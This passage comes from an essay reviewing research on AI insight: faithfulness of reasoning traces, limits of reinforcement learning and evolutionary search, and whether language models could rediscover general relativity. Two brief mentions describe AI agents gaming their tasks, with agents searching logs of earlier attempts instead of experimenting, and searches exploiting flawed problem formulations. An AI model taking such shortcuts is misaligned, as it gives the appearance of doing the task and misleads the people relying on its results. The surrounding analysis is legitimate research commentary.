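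*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), a later study of the same task, confirmed that the new arrangements form but found that models often can't use them flexibly. In some cases an arrangement formed early and then deteriorated as the list went on. A network can therefore contain a suitable encoding and still fail to use it, just as a model can find a better reading of a rebus and then drop it.

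*TACIT* (2026) makes a bolder comparison with human insight. It describes a model that gradually transforms its input into a solution path. No progress is visible for the first 68% of the process, and then almost the whole path appears within the next 2%. The paper likens this to an impasse followed by an aha moment. But a lack of visible progress is weak evidence of an impasse because, as the paper suggests, the solution may be forming internally all along.

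### Does the written "wait" affect the answer?

Even when a trace contains a sensible change of mind, the model may not use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a trace affects the final answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They repeated this with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, in case those steps alone were enough to determine the answer. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. If changing a step moves the model's confidence from 90% to 88% in the first test and from 40% to 30% in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06.

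Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6, a very large model, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by Qwen 3.6, which has 35 billion weights. Removing the lower-scoring half of a model's steps preserved most of its accuracy, but removing the high-scoring ones quickly reduced it. Some decorative steps were self-checks of the kind people call aha moments.

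A check with a low score can still be real. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has checked it, even though the second addition changed nothing. Zhao and colleagues found a more worrying result when they put errors into the earlier steps and left a correct check in place. Using the check would have led the model to the right answer, but its answer sometimes followed the errors instead.

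They could partly repair this by changing the model's internal activity. They compared the activity at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and found a direction of change that made a model pay more attention to a step. Pushing the activity in that direction during the ignored checks recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of cases. In those cases, the model could use the correction already in its text once the intervention made it do so.

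These experiments tested changes to numbers, not changes of representation. It is easy to alter a wrong digit in a calculation slightly and measure the effect on the answer. A line such as "count the losers instead" contains no digits, and it matters because of the steps it makes unnecessary. To test whether a model uses such a line, researchers would have to replace it with a different way of setting up the problem and see whether the rest of the solution changed.

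## Problems a model never solves at first: reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

If a language model finds a better way to set up a problem while answering it, the discovery is lost when the run ends. Reinforcement learning can preserve the discovery in the model's weights. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a verifier checks them, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

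A widely used version, called GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for its group. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.125, so training makes the correct answer more likely with a weight of 0.875 and each wrong answer less likely with a weight of 0.125, before some rescaling. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

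This makes rare successes hard to use. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a batch of 1,000 attempts will include a success about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but a group of eight will include one only about 0.8% of the time. With eight attempts per training pass, the first success would take about 125 passes on average. With a success rate of zero, there would never be anything to reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that failed this way. Its reward stayed at zero from the first step and began to rise only when the trainers started with an easier task.

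So can this kind of training give a model a new approach, or does it only make existing ones more reliable?

### Success over many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by letting both try each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights and worked on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

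The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

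Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 very hard school problems that it had answered correctly at least once, and they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the problems. In a check of only two problems, the base model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's answers. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because it had learned approaches from the stronger model.

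*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) states this pattern as a theorem. Liu treats a model as choosing at random from a fixed set of strategies, and training as raising the probability of those that succeed more often on average. Suppose one strategy always solves 90 problems out of 100, another always solves the other ten, and the model starts by choosing each half the time. If training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 50% to 82% across all 100 problems, but falls from 50% to 10% on the ten. Liu proved that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, training always lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

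Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes most of that conclusion by fixing the strategies and their success rates from the start. Training can then change only how often the model chooses each strategy. The theorem does not cover a run that improves a strategy or builds a new one.

### Gains hidden by losses

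Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that a model can become able to solve some problems during training while losing the ability to solve others. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its single-attempt accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

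Their explanation is that most of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise its success rate at 256 attempts. But it can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts performance on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places the losses mainly on borderline problems, where training can commit a model to a wrong approach before a rare correct answer turns up.

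Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though the model later lost more problems than it gained. These early gains are weak evidence of a new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, is more persuasive. The model's success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

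This version of training can still change the model when there is nothing to reward, because it gives each wrong answer −1 instead of comparing it with the group. This makes failed attempts less likely and other answers more likely, which is a little like Ohlsson's theory that failure weakens the encoding a solver is using. The penalty doesn't indicate which other answers are better, so it can help only if the model already has some chance of trying one.

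Chen and colleagues then built a method that concentrates training on such problems. On a set of 30 competition problems, it raised the share solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems. On the other three test sets, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. So far, the method has been better at preventing losses than at improving on the base model.

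### Better steps can solve new problems

A model can also solve new problems without any new idea. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets all five right only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so 128 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time.

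They tested this with four invented systems of algebra, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that combined two to five. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the separate steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Some problems went from practically unsolvable to reliably solvable, while performance on others got worse.

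Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, and in practical terms it is. But the model sets up the problem in the same way as before and only makes fewer mistakes, so it isn't insight. Both sides of the dispute count solved problems, which can't distinguish a new approach from an old one carried out more carefully.

### From no successes to nearly all

One early reply to Yue and colleagues was that their models had not trained long enough. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 project in prolonged training, which reported gains on puzzles that the base model had done poorly on, with letters arranged in two dimensions. But such runs mix many kinds of problem, so it is hard to tell what the model learned and how.

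Sun and colleagues therefore built DELTA, a set of programming problems sorted into narrow families. One group comes from *Manufactoria*, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game that no model could have seen. In one family, the program has to accept every robot whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion weights made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and solved none of them.

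Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions, failed because no program passed all its tests. Training then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed, but scores soon levelled off, with almost no program passing every test. When training went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's score stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

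Such a small improvement could matter partly because each training step produced 768 programs, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. If one program in 1,000 is correct, more than half of the steps will contain a success. Partial credit therefore only had to raise the success rate slightly above zero for ordinary sampling to produce correct programs that could be rewarded.

The same method failed on a harder *Manufactoria* family, where scores for partial success rose a little but no program passed all its tests. Training on an easier family first could replace partial credit, but only if the two families were related. Practice on problems with other tape patterns led to near-complete success, but practice on equally hard problems that treated the tape as a binary number did not.

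DELTA is good evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes get a model to solve problems it had always failed. It is weaker evidence that the model's representation changed, because Sun and colleagues recorded which programs passed, not how the model encoded the puzzle. The model may already have been able to search for a sequence, and only needed to learn how to write that search in an unfamiliar language. Given 12,800 failures in a row, its average chance of success was probably below about 1 in 4,000, but not necessarily zero.

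### Harder, combined and different problems

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly for changes of approach. Its three kinds of problem draw on Boden's distinction between exploring and transforming a space of ideas. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems. Compositional problems combine two skills the model practised separately. Transformative problems look like the training problems but need a different method.

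One training problem is to find how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Listing cases works well enough. The transformative version is to find the number of words of length n that can be made from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Listing cases is now hopeless, but there is a short solution. Without limits there would be 3ⁿ words, and the limits exclude only the three words made of a single repeated letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. The solver counts what the rules exclude, as with counting losers in a tennis tournament.

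OMEGA trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems per experiment. DELTA later used the same three categories for programs that simulate bouncing balls.

| Kind of test | OMEGA, mathematics | DELTA, bouncing balls |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions | Up 53 points on logic puzzles, 8 on geometry | 50–75% on the easiest new level, under 10% on the hardest |
| Combined skills | Little or no gain for most pairs | 60–70% on several pairs, from near zero |
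| Different method | Near zero for most problems | Near zero |

The programs in DELTA may have been easier to combine because a programmer can join code for a moving box to code for gravity, while combining two mathematical methods often takes another idea.

The failure on transformative tests came partly from the training, which rewarded the familiar method on every problem and never rewarded the model for dropping it. Luchins similarly trained people to use one method for water-jar problems. On one type of matrix problem, the model's score on the transformative version fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards. This looks like a mental set produced by otherwise successful training.

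These were short runs on small models, so the near-zero scores may not hold for the much larger systems of 2026. But the runs show that a model can improve greatly at a type of problem without becoming more likely to find a different way of solving it.

One way to help a stuck model is to let it write easier problems for itself. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined the most helpful of these for 100 competition problems. Most made the original problem smaller or added a restriction, and very few taught the trick the original needed. A smaller case often shows a pattern that may lead a solver to a new encoding, but the method mostly works by making partial success possible.

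### Programs that improve programs

Evolutionary search keeps its discoveries outside the model. FunSearch (2023) was an early system that used a language model to evolve programs, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is its better-known successor. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve stores a population of programs, asks language models to change them, scores the results and uses the best as starting points for the next round. The models' weights do not change during the search.

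A typical task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A checker can confirm that no circles overlap and add up the radii, so even a tiny improvement raises the score. Open-source versions of AlphaEvolve soon matched or passed it on such tasks. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, three language models beat AlphaEvolve's reported score on a packing problem, and a fourth, smaller model did so after a longer run.

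The evolutionary part may matter less than it seems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 on each run. The first method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best one. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Neither method favoured programs with better scores during the search.

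On one of the nine problems, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform, every method reached 0.3521, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve had already reached the same value, improving on the previous record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem in a form that was easier to optimise and allowed more kinds of function. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement almost 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

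This is the clearest comparison in this literature between searching within an encoding and changing it. The systems could write any program, but people had fixed what the program must produce and how to score it. Advice from people also changed the results within one encoding. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known score in all three runs with expert hints about packing circles, and in one of three without them.

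Better search still matters on some problems. In a problem about arranging spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while the three methods in the comparison reached at most 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap can't be credited to evolution alone.

### Refining and roaming

Models also differ in how they search. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (April 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary procedure on eight tasks. The tasks included planning short routes between cities, finding equations that fit data, writing rules for packing boxes and improving prompts. Each run lasted 30 rounds with ten proposals per round, and the study produced 72,000 proposals in total.

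Models that did well on a task without search usually got better final results with search, but this explained only part of the difference in final results. The models that searched well made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. Those that searched poorly kept jumping to distant regions, where they occasionally found something better and then stalled. In a task that involved planning a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Mistral model began at about the same level, but only Gemini kept improving.

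The average novelty of a model's proposals, measured by their distance from everything tried before, did not predict its final score. Novelty helped only when the search was already concentrated around good solutions. Mixing in proposals from a model that was worse at refining solutions lowered the final score, most clearly for routes and box packing. This is evidence that better refinement raises the final score, although the added model may have differed in other ways.

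The main finding is somewhat circular, since a run that often beats its own best score will tend to end with a high one. The procedure also gave novelty little chance to help, because it bred new proposals only from the top 20% of the population, so an unusual idea that started out worse would rarely have descendants. And the tasks suited small steps, because a slightly shorter route always counts as progress. Zhang and colleagues showed how to search well when the score is a good guide, but Kohler's apes had a different problem, since every step toward the way round their bars took them further from the food.

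### When the score misleads

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search for such cases in 2008. It ignores progress toward the goal and keeps candidates that behave differently from any seen before. In their experiments, this got simulated robots through a maze with misleading dead ends more reliably than rewarding them for getting closer to the exit. Once robots have visited every dead end, a new robot has to go somewhere else to count as different.

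Searching for novelty works in a maze because there are a limited number of places to go. The hidden-parity puzzle can have far too many subsets to try, and wrong guesses give no clue to the right one, so choosing new guesses is no better than going through a list. The mutilated chessboard has a further difficulty, because a solver could spend years laying dominoes in new arrangements, and every one would count as novel if novelty were measured by where the dominoes lie. To reach the colour argument, the solver would have to value new ways of describing the board. Any measure of novelty depends on a choice of which differences count, and that choice is part of the representation.

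More varied solutions can also be less useful. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, trained small networks to connect distant concepts by chains of links, following rules about which kinds of link to use or avoid. As the researchers added rules, the networks failed more often by breaking them than by being unoriginal. The trade-off between novelty and usefulness persisted as the networks grew, but the largest had only about 100 million weights, too few to conclude much about current models.

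A practical compromise is to protect a few different approaches from early elimination, rather than reward novelty for its own sake. Chen and colleagues did something similar in reinforcement learning by training less on problems the model could already solve. The tradeoff was a slightly lower single-attempt score than the best rival method's on all four of their test sets.

### Samples, variety and partial credit

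More samples are enough when the model has a small but not negligible chance of producing the right approach. In the five-step example from Wang and colleagues, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time needs about 1,230 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one full solution. Raising the success rate per step to 70% cuts this to about 17. With 20 steps, the model would need nearly 100 billion attempts at 30% and a few thousand at 70% for the same chance. Sampling can therefore make up for unreliable steps in a short solution, but hardly ever in a long one.

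Encouraging variety has mostly preserved approaches that the model already had. This is important because Yue and colleagues found that base models could solve some problems that their trained versions no longer could. The experiment that used only failures for training may have gone further by pushing a model away from what it usually tried, but nobody has shown that the solutions it then found used a new encoding.

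In DELTA, partial credit raised the model's success rate above zero where more attempts with an all-or-nothing reward had not. This worked because passing some tests was a step toward passing all of them. As with the staircase targets that networks can learn, someone had to know which steps to reward, and on the harder family of problems, rewarding those steps did not lead the model to a solution.

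None of these explains the improvement from 0.3521 to 0.3482, which came from people rewriting the problem. A program could try to do the same by searching over representations, proposing several formulations, spending $20 on a search in each and using the resulting bounds as scores. It would also need to prove that each formulation still answers the original question, because a search will readily exploit one that doesn't.

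## General relativity: a new theory with almost no error to correct

A score gives a search little guidance once it is nearly perfect. Newton's theory of gravity was in roughly that position in 1907, when it fitted almost every measurement. By November 1915 Albert Einstein had replaced it with general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time instead of a force. In this theory, a planet circles the sun because it follows the straightest available path through curved space and time.

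In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues from this case that large language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing such a theory. His argument is one of the most explicit recent attempts to show that some discoveries need more than search.

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Induction works out a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

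Zahavy's first premise is that Newton's theory left almost no error to correct. The only known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun drifts about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts. That is about one part in 12 million of each orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to drive it towards curved spacetime. Zahavy adds that a system looking for the shortest description of the data might also have chosen Vulcan, because curved geometry makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

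The second premise is that deduction cannot supply its own axioms. Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, but someone has to come up with those assumptions first.

Zahavy concludes that Einstein used abduction, since neither induction nor deduction explains where his ideas came from. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates steadily through empty space. Objects the physicist lets go of all seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein took gravity and acceleration to be the same thing locally, which is called the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes this idea came from imagined bodily experience, which a system trained on text lacks. He proposes giving AI systems simulated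 physical worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

### Two theories that could not both be true

The first premise is right about measurements, but a contradiction between two theories is also a kind of error. Under special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, no influence travels faster than light, whereas in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. If the sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once under Newton's theory, but not for another eight minutes under special relativity. Both theories agreed with nearly all the data, but at least one had to be wrong.

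Zahavy says that a clash of this kind, between action at a distance and the new field theories, started Einstein's search. He also thinks an AI system could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as a program finds bugs in code. This is a significant concession, because a contradiction is an error signal. Gradient descent cannot follow that signal, however, because it shows only that some assumption must be dropped, not which one.

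Another clue for Einstein was that bodies of every weight and material fall at the same rate, which experiments had by then confirmed to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory fits this only on the assumption that two kinds of mass, resistance to a push and response to gravity, happen to be equal. Kaplan and Simon's rule for the mutilated chessboard, to notice what stays the same, would have led directly to this clue.

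These clues still didn't single out curved spacetime as Einstein came to describe it. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked out a rival theory that was also consistent with special relativity and in which all bodies also fall at the same rate. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit counts heavily against it. Nordström's theory gives an extra drift of about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction, while Einstein's draft theory of 1913 gives 18 in the right direction and his final theory gives 43. The discrepancy was too small to push anyone towards a new theory, but it was large enough for physicists to choose between theories that had already been written down. Physics has no equivalent of the proof checkers behind many of the AI proofs of 2026, but Mercury's orbit provided a usable test in this case.

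### Eight years of work

Einstein began with the idea of the falling man, but in 1912 his theory still had no curved spacetime, and the speed of light in it varied with the strength of gravity. That year he realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. They drew up a list of requirements for the new theory, including that it should reduce to Newton's theory wherever gravity is weak.

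Grossmann found the right mathematical object, the Riemann curvature tensor, and derived from it something very close to the final equations. He and Einstein then dropped this approach because they wrongly concluded that it didn't reduce to Newton's theory for weak, unchanging gravitational fields. They had made a false assumption about what such fields look like. Instead they published ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning, which Einstein spent two years trying to justify. In November 1915 he returned to the earlier approach and sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the finished equations.

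Zahavy calls the years from 1913 to 1915 "a grueling, mechanical search" and compares them to what current AI systems do. But that description makes it harder to attribute the whole discovery to one jump. The biggest change in representation, from gravity as a force to gravity as geometry, came five years after Einstein imagined the falling man, and he and Grossmann reached it by looking for mathematics that met their list of requirements. They also found the right encoding but rejected it because of a faulty test, as reasoning models do when they drop a better reading of a rebus. This leaves only the equivalence principle itself for a special process to explain.

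### What a simulated lift would show

A simulator is not an obvious source for that principle, although it seems like one. Suppose a programmer in 1907 could have used the accepted physics of the day to simulate two lifts, one accelerating through space and one standing on the Earth. Balls would fall the same way in both, so a system that explored both might detect the resemblance.

Light would behave differently in the two lifts. While a beam crosses an accelerating lift three metres wide, the floor gets closer to it by about half a millionth of a billionth of a metre, less than the width of a proton. In the accepted wave theory gravity had no effect on light, so in the lift on the Earth the beam would go straight. The simulation would therefore count against Einstein's idea. Einstein assumed that the two lifts were alike in every respect and concluded that gravity bends light. He can't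 have got that conclusion from bodily sensation, imagined or real, because nobody could feel an effect that small.

A system can learn from a simulated world only the rules its builders put in, deliberately or not. The simulation may still be good practice in designing experiments. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has tried this by having AI agents try to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents searched the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

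### From "unlikely" to "incapable"

Even if both of Zahavy's premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. A system trained on the positions of planets would have near-zero error, but a language model is trained on text, where its error is never close to zero. That text includes physicists' objections to action at a distance. Besides, once training ends, a model works on a problem without gradient descent, so it doesn't need a gradient pointing towards the answer.

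Training by induction also doesn't restrict a model to inductive conclusions. Language models often make claims that no data supports, which people call hallucinations when they are wrong. It is easy to propose new axioms but hard to propose and recognise good ones, because the possibilities are endless. Wiggins's framework had the same difficulty with its universe of rule sets, and people have it too. Zahavy may well be right that current models would fail, but his argument supports the claim that they are unlikely to succeed much more strongly than the claim that they are incapable of it.

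His own examples also weaken the stronger claim. He counts the ARC puzzles as a test of abductive reasoning, because a solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. By that standard, a model that solves them already does some abduction, and the ability it lacks would be imagining a situation that needs explaining.

Direct tests find that language models have some ability at abduction, but that it is weak. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) found no generally accepted definition of abduction for language models and judged their ability to be at an early stage. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026), models generally did worse on abduction than on deduction, and showed human-like biases towards believable conclusions. Abduction may simply be harder, which would explain the lower scores.

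Several replies to Zahavy appeared in August 2026, including *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) and a blog post titled "Hot take: LLM can 'jump'". *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests one of them, overriding the standard answer when it doesn't fit. Several models passed, but the test supplies the constraints that rule out the standard answer, so it resembles telling people working on the nine-dot puzzle they may draw outside the dots. Einstein had to decide for himself which standard assumption to give up.

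Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, locate the gap elsewhere, in asking the right questions and inventing principles to guide a theory. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and give examples of AI producing the first two. For the third, which includes general relativity, they put only a question mark. They also point out that a system which only maps inputs to outputs can't go through a crisis, because it contains no explicit assumption to contradict. Researchers can only retrain it. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to researchers' choice to build systems for prediction, which gives useful results sooner, and don't argue that AI systems must work this way.

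### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy's first premise has better support in a simpler case, Newton's law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

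They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that fit the network's predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

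This comparison is a little unfair to the network. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall alike. The network was given only paths, so it had almost no way to infer the planet's mass, which it needed to calculate the force. But that can't explain why it got the distance wrong. The network could follow planets very accurately without having anything like a single law of gravity.

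In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also simplified the task to one planet moving round a fixed sun.

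The result then depended on how many past positions the network received as input. The table shows how accurately Liu and colleagues could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions the network can see | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses without explaining them. With two positions it worked more like Newton, who explained orbits by the force of gravity.

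A network that sees only two positions of a planet has to compute the sun's pull to predict the next one, because two positions cover too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse. For example, a planet circling the sun at radius 1 might move from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in 0.2 units of time. If it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (0.960, 0.397), but it is actually at (0.921, 0.389). The difference points towards the sun and has a length of 0.04, which is the acceleration due to gravity, here 1, times 0.2².

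But the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because 100 positions average out the noise. Reducing the error therefore favoured Kepler's encoding over Newton's, even though Newton's explains far more. This is the best evidence for Zahavy's point that low error doesn't lead to deep theory. However, the same kind of network found the force once the researchers restricted its input to two positions, which counts against structural incapacity. People still did the transforming, in Boden's sense. They knew to choose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they could find the force inside the network only because they were looking for it.

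One remedy would be to judge AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how well they predict. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, suggests this, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on AI and Einstein-style breakthroughs. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that encodes forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

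### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that networks with good outputs often have a disorderly internal encoding, which they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one way of doing arithmetic for calculus and another for physics. An improvement to one then doesn't carry over to the other. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background. The network with a different law of gravity for each sample looks fractured.

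Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program bred new ones from them. Each image comes from a small network that takes the position of a point and outputs its colour. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull as a Picbreeder network. Every unit in these networks also produces a picture, so they could compare the two at each stage. The Picbreeder network built the skull from orderly parts that it reused, while the trained network built it from a patchwork. Changing weights in the Picbreeder network varied the skull in much more meaningful ways than changing weights in the trained one.

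Kumar and colleagues describe their setting as a toy one. They say that some uses of gradient descent may not have the problem, and they expect other methods to have it too when they optimize for one fixed target. Besides lacking a target, Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in that its networks grew from very small ones and people chose every step, perhaps preferring images with an obvious structure.

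A patchwork can also survive easily when a network is trained on a single picture. Training covers every point of the skull, so the network can fit the picture without generalising and can treat each region separately without penalty. In modular addition, the training data left gaps, and gradient descent replaced the patchwork of memorised answers with circles, which are close to the unified encoding that Kumar and colleagues hope for. Large language models probably contain both patchworks and unified encodings. If the hypothesis is right, tangled encodings would do the most harm where there is little data, which is also where physicists need new theories.

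### A model that has never heard of 1915

A more direct test is to train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed this in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes testing whether AI systems can rediscover known scientific breakthroughs on their own.

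The cutoff year matters because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could already have read the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model can't produce. Finding the curved geometry and the equations would still be a remarkable achievement, but on Zahavy's account it would mostly be a matter of search. Testing whether a model can arrive at the equivalence principle itself would require training texts that stop in 1906.

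Some people have already trained models on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built one with 3.29 billion weights. According to its documentation, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then from physics texts, and finally by reinforcement learning on contradictions. This last stage was meant to train it on the kind of error that motivated Einstein. Hla gave the model descriptions of observations that physicists of the time couldn't explain, and also of Einstein's lift. 张 reports that when asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, imitating the style of old physics books without connecting the facts.

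These failures are weak evidence about larger models, since current ones are trained on hundreds of times as much text. A success would also have been hard to interpret, because Hla knew which observations turned out to matter, and choosing them is part of the discovery. Random variation would also produce one promising phrase among many poor answers, and the model had no way to identify that phrase as the one to pursue.

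Collections of old texts can also contain later knowledge. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights, that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to 张, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because archives contain wrong dates and scanning mixes documents up. A single misdated article on Einstein could spoil the result of the 1911 test.

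Grading the steps separately would be more informative than asking only whether the model arrives at Einstein's equations. Examiners could record whether it notices unprompted that Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity, whether it proposes a theory that removes the conflict, and what drift in Mercury's orbit that theory predicts. A model that independently reached something like Nordström's theory would fail Hassabis's test, but it would have changed its representation of gravity with almost no prediction error to correct.

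## The AI proofs of 2026: new ideas or wider search?

In Hassabis's test, an AI system has to repeat a discovery that people have already made. In 2026, AI systems made new discoveries in mathematics, where a proof can settle a question without new data. For each result, we need to find out whether the decisive step was an object found by search, a known tool applied in a new area, or a new concept.

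### The Jacobian counterexample

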